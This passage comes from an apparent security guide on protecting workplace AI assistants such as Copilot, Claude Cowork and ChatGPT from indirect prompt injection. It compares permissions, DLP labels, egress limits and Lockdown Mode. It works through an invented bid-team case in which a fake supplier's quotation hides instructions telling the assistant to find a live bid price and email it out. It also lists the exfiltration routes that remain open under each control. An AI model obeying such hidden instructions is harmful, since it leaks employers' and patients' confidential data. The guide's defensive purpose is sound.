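Skills are easier to miss. Copilot Cowork automatically loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive, and PromptArmor warns that administrators have little oversight of them. However, Microsoft says its audit log records when someone adds, removes or shares a skill, so administrators can at least look for new ones.

The inventory should also record which model each tool uses, because some models resist injection much better than others. Microsoft says administrators can turn off individual models in Copilot Cowork. The inventory needs frequent updates. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) advertises more than 100 alerts since January about changes to Claude, such as features that are on by default.

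An inventory takes staff time but prevents no work until the employer removes a tool that someone was using.

### Narrower file permissions

Narrower permissions limit what an assistant can find after it has followed a hidden instruction. SharePoint administrators have two main ways to set this limit. They can change who may open a site, or they can leave its permissions alone and use Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting to hide it from Copilot and company-wide search.

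Hiding a site is a useful temporary measure. The hospital in the heart clinic example could hide the site containing the billing spreadsheet while someone works out who needs it. But Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that the change can take more than a week on a site with over 500,000 items. The setting also does not work on OneDrive, where staff keep their own files.

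Until July 2026, hiding a site had a more serious gap because Copilot could still find files the user had recently opened, often those on current patients or live bids. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this gap by the end of the month and remove the Copilot buttons from hidden sites.

Employees can then no longer ask Copilot about those files, even if they are allowed to read them. Microsoft also warns that hiding too many sites leads to incomplete or inaccurate answers. Changing the permissions instead avoids this for people who need the files, but someone has to decide who needs them.

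### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Highly Confidential", on a file or email. In Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, an administrator can create a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from reading items with selected labels. Copilot may still list a blocked item as a source, but the item's contents never enter the context window, so an attacker's instruction cannot make the model send them out.

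According to Microsoft, the policy does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025. It covered files only in SharePoint and OneDrive until an update extended it to other locations, including the employee's own computer. Microsoft expected to finish releasing that update in June 2026, according to Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026).

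Purview can also block requests that contain sensitive data, such as a Social Security number. This helps when an employee pastes in a patient's details, but does little against indirect injection because Purview checks only the text the employee enters. It would not block "Summarise my recent mail", which contains nothing sensitive, even if one of the emails contained malicious instructions. It also does not scan files uploaded with the request.

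A label that encrypts the file gives separate protection, because Copilot can then return the file's text only if the user has the right to extract its contents as well as view them. An employer can therefore let staff read a document without letting Copilot use it.

Labels and DLP block some of the work people buy an assistant to do. For example, a bid writer could not have it summarise a blocked pricing sheet. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* rates the effect on users as "High". Someone also has to label the files correctly, which is a particular problem for contractors whose agencies mark CUI inconsistently.

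#### When Copilot ignored the labels

This kind of policy failed in Copilot Chat in early 2026, as Microsoft confirmed in a notice quoted by Windows Central.

A Microsoft spokesperson later told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that access controls and data protection policies "remained intact" and that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see. The permission check did hold, but the customer had added a DLP policy to keep the assistant away from emails its user could open. That extra restriction is the one that matters in a prompt injection, because the attacker works through the employee's own access.

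TechRadar pointed out that Copilot could presumably read whole conversations in the Sent and Drafts folders, including messages from other people. An administrator who tested the policy only on the inbox would have missed the fault. A better test is to put a made-up, labelled email in every folder and ask Copilot about each one. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so administrators should wait that long before testing. The test is worth repeating after major updates.

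### Connectors and web access

Turning off web search stops an assistant from finding hostile web pages. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, web search is on by default, except in the government cloud (GCC). Administrators can turn it off everywhere or only in Work mode, where Copilot uses the company's mail and files. The second option keeps web pages away from most private data and still lets employees research public information in Web mode.

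If web search were off in Work mode, employees could not combine internal documents and web results in a single request. One of Microsoft's examples is a request to summarise an internal strategy document and check whether another company has announced something similar. The employee would have to do this in two steps.

Web search could also create a privacy problem for hospitals even without an attacker. Copilot writes its own search queries, which can include details from the employee's request or an open document, such as a patient's name, and sends them to Bing. Microsoft removes the user's identity from these queries but states that HIPAA compliance does not apply to them.

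In workspaces that an organisation manages, ChatGPT administrators can choose which apps staff may connect and what each app may do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because it supplies data that a thief might want but changes nothing in the app. It advises against letting the assistant write to an app if an outsider might see the result. For example, a comment added to a document that a supplier can open could give the supplier confidential text. With writing turned off, the employee would have to add the comment by hand.

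### Egress control and Lockdown Mode

Egress control is meant to stop data as it leaves. A company can use a firewall to block unapproved destinations, but this works only on traffic that crosses its network. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains that Claude Cowork runs on the employee's computer, whereas Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud. The firewall could therefore block a request from Claude Cowork, but most requests from Copilot Cowork would not pass through it.

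One exception is when Copilot Cowork carries out a web task in the Edge browser on the employee's machine, where it follows the company's Edge lists of permitted and blocked sites. An administrator can also turn this kind of browsing off. For traffic that starts in the vendor's cloud, the customer depends on whatever limits the vendor offers.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a set of such limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for several managed plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT for Healthcare. On June 4, OpenAI began to extend it to personal accounts and to ChatGPT Business accounts that customers set up themselves. The mode removes features that an attacker could use to send data out:

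| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only | Checking today's prices or a new tender notice |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Seeing product photos or charts from websites |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Long research tasks and tasks on websites |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | Testing a program that needs live data |
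| Downloading files for analysis | Off | The employee has to upload each file |

With this protection, for example, ChatGPT reads a saved copy of a web page from OpenAI's own network. No request reaches the attacker's server, so no web address can carry data to it, whether or not the model recognises the attack. The saved page can still contain hidden instructions that may distort the answer.

Lockdown Mode leaves several routes for data theft open. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own internet setting. Customers can use that setting to restrict Codex to listed domains and certain types of request. The domain list matters more, because even a request that only fetches a page can carry data in its URL. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode also leaves control of connected apps to the administrator. If an app can send email, an attacker may still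 be able to use it to steal data. OpenAI says the mode should substantially reduce the risk of data theft but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

Managed workspaces enforce the mode more strictly. An administrator assigns it through a role, and giving the employee another role does not cancel the restrictions. Users with a personal or self-managed Business account can turn the mode off for a single chat, so a small clinic with that kind of account would rely on its staff to leave it on.

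OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. That advice seems too narrow for regulated work. A hospital clerk who opens referrals from strangers all day may be a less prominent target than an executive, but gives attackers more opportunities and can often access thousands of patients' records.

### Blocking AI browsers and banning assistants

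Some employers block a whole type of product. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which can summarise pages and carry out tasks on websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons included indirect prompt injection, stolen login details and agents that make costly mistakes when buying things. Gartner also worried that employees would use the browser to complete their security training.

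The advice to block AI browsers was simple to follow for new products such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, but mainstream browsers were gaining the same features. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, one of the two features in Gartner's definition is an AI sidebar that can summarise the page in an open tab, and Chrome now has a sidebar for Google's Gemini. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* argues that restricting Chrome is much harder for most organisations than blocking Atlas or Comet, and reports a flaw that let a browser extension hijack Chrome's Gemini sidebar. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser for businesses, but the difficulty is real, because an employer that cannot remove Chrome or Edge has to turn off individual AI features instead.

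Gartner also expects the share of employers using browsers they can manage centrally to rise from 10 percent to 25 percent by 2028, according to Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers*. That would make it easier to allow some AI features and block others.

Bans on assistants can also be temporary. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot in March 2024 because of concern that House data could leak to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, it announced that staff would get Copilot. A ban prevents injection through the banned tool while staff comply, but it gives them a reason to use unapproved tools.

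### A separate assistant for outside documents

An employer can use one assistant to read documents from outside the organisation and another to work with private data. If the assistant that opens a supplier's quotation cannot search the company's files, an instruction hidden in the quotation can distort the summary but can expose only what the employee has given that assistant.

Some products can already work this way. According to Microsoft's guidance on web search, Copilot Chat cannot draw on an organisation's files, emails or chats, unlike the full Microsoft 365 Copilot. But the confidential-email fault involved a chat view that did read mail, so an employer should test its own version before relying on this limit. A document tool such as Google's NotebookLM could work this way too if staff gave it only the outsider's files.

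Employers can also give the assistant its own account. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, when Claude works in a team's shared chat channels, it uses service accounts that the employer sets up, and its access depends on the channel rather than the person asking. For example, an employer could create a channel for quotations and give Claude no access to pricing files there.

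ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is less suited to varying restrictions by task in managed workspaces, because it applies through a role assigned to a person. Someone who reads outside documents in the morning and needs live research in the afternoon would have the same restrictions all day.

Separation makes comparison slower, because an employee who wants to check a quotation against internal budgets has to copy the relevant figures across. Copying the whole summary would be risky because it might contain the attacker's instructions.

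### Approval, logging and training

Requiring an employee's approval stops the theft just before data leaves, provided that the request appears in time and the employee can judge it. Administrators can turn off actions that staff cannot judge, as ChatGPT's controls for connected apps allow. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, recommends human approval for actions that involve sensitive data or running code, according to Help Net Security. Requiring approval prevents these tasks from running unattended, such as overnight or while the employee is in a meeting.

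Logs and alerts rarely stop the first theft, but they can shorten an attack and reduce the number of people an organisation has to notify. For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft records prompts, responses and references to the files involved. Investigators can also search the full text of conversations, the files Cowork created, and the user's mail and Teams messages. Content missing from Cowork's activity display might therefore be recoverable from the message itself, if nobody has deleted it. Purview has an alert template for risky AI use, including prompt injection, but it covers only attacks that Microsoft's software detects.

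Other products' records are more scattered. Claude has no single log of every action it takes in shared channels, and Harmonic Security considers the connected services' logs the most authoritative. Logging does not block any employee action, and it creates another store of sensitive text that needs protection.

An attack like EchoLeak needs only seconds, but many organisations would struggle to investigate one quickly. *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing*, from the data-security software vendor Kiteworks, reports that half of the 459 organisations in its 2026 survey could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47 percent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and detection and response could take hours or even days.

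Training is most useful before an attack begins, when it can persuade staff not to connect a personal chatbot to their work mailbox or upload a skill they found online. It does not help them see invisible text, and in a zero-click attack they may have nothing suspicious to notice. Training takes a few hours of staff time. In a survey of 6,500 people in seven countries, 58 percent of AI users had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*.

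### Applying the controls to a bid team

Suppose eight people at a defence contractor write bids with an AI assistant that can search their mail and files, browse the web, query the customer database, save documents and send email. The company and its figures are invented. A criminal posing as a supplier emails a quotation containing hidden instructions for the assistant to find the company's price for a current bid and send it outside the company. The company adds controls one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

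| Control added | What changes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The company disconnects a note-taking tool that two people had linked to their mailboxes | Attack through the approved assistant |
| Narrower permissions | The assistant can find 3 live bids instead of 140 old and new ones | Take the price of a live bid |
| Labels and DLP | The assistant cannot read the pricing workbook | Find the price in an unlabelled email |
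| Limits on connectors and web access | The assistant cannot reach web pages or the customer database | Use the quotation, which came by email |
| Egress control | The assistant cannot load outside images or make web requests, even through saved files | Make the assistant email the price |
| Separate assistant for outside documents | An assistant with no access to company data reads the quotations | Put the instructions in the body of an email |
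| Approval for risky actions | An employee must approve the full text and address of each outgoing email | Succeed if a busy employee approves without reading |
| Logging and alerts | The company can discover what left | Keep a price that has already gone |
| Training | Staff learn to check outgoing figures and report odd drafts | Use an undiscovered flaw in the vendor's software |

The first four controls reduce what the attacker can take but don't stop the theft. Theft becomes much harder once the company restricts web requests and outgoing email, because the attacker then needs an employee's mistake or a new flaw.

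The company could go further and stop the assistant from sending email at all. Bid writers would have to copy each draft into their mail program, which might take a few minutes a day. They would still have to read the drafts, but a hidden instruction could no longer make the assistant send one. The DLP policy disrupts this team's work more, because the assistant can no longer help with the pricing section of a bid.

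### Where a small organisation could start

A small organisation cannot introduce all nine controls at once, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones, especially those that work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

1. **List the tools and disconnect those nobody needs.** Every later setting depends on knowing what is connected, and this step requires no new software.
2. **Close unnecessary exits.** Turn off automatic sending, web search alongside private data, and any connector that can write where outsiders can read. Require approval for the outgoing messages that remain. These changes often take minutes.
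3. **Turn on logging and examine a sample.** An organisation cannot create a missing record after a theft, so this should come before slower work.
4. **Correct the most widely shared folders.** This can greatly reduce the harm from a theft, but someone has to decide who needs each folder. Hiding the worst ones from the assistant gives that person time.
5. **Train staff on a few specific rules.** They should ask before connecting a tool or uploading a skill, and report any message the assistant sent without being asked. By this stage, the employer can also tell them which tools they may use.
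6. **Add labels and DLP for the most sensitive files.** These controls need consistent labelling and regular tests, and they block legitimate work, so a small set of files is a better start than the whole archive.
7. **Set up a separate assistant for outside documents.** This changes how people work and may require another product. A clinic that receives dozens of referrals a day should do it straight after closing the exits, because strangers' documents are its main source of risk.
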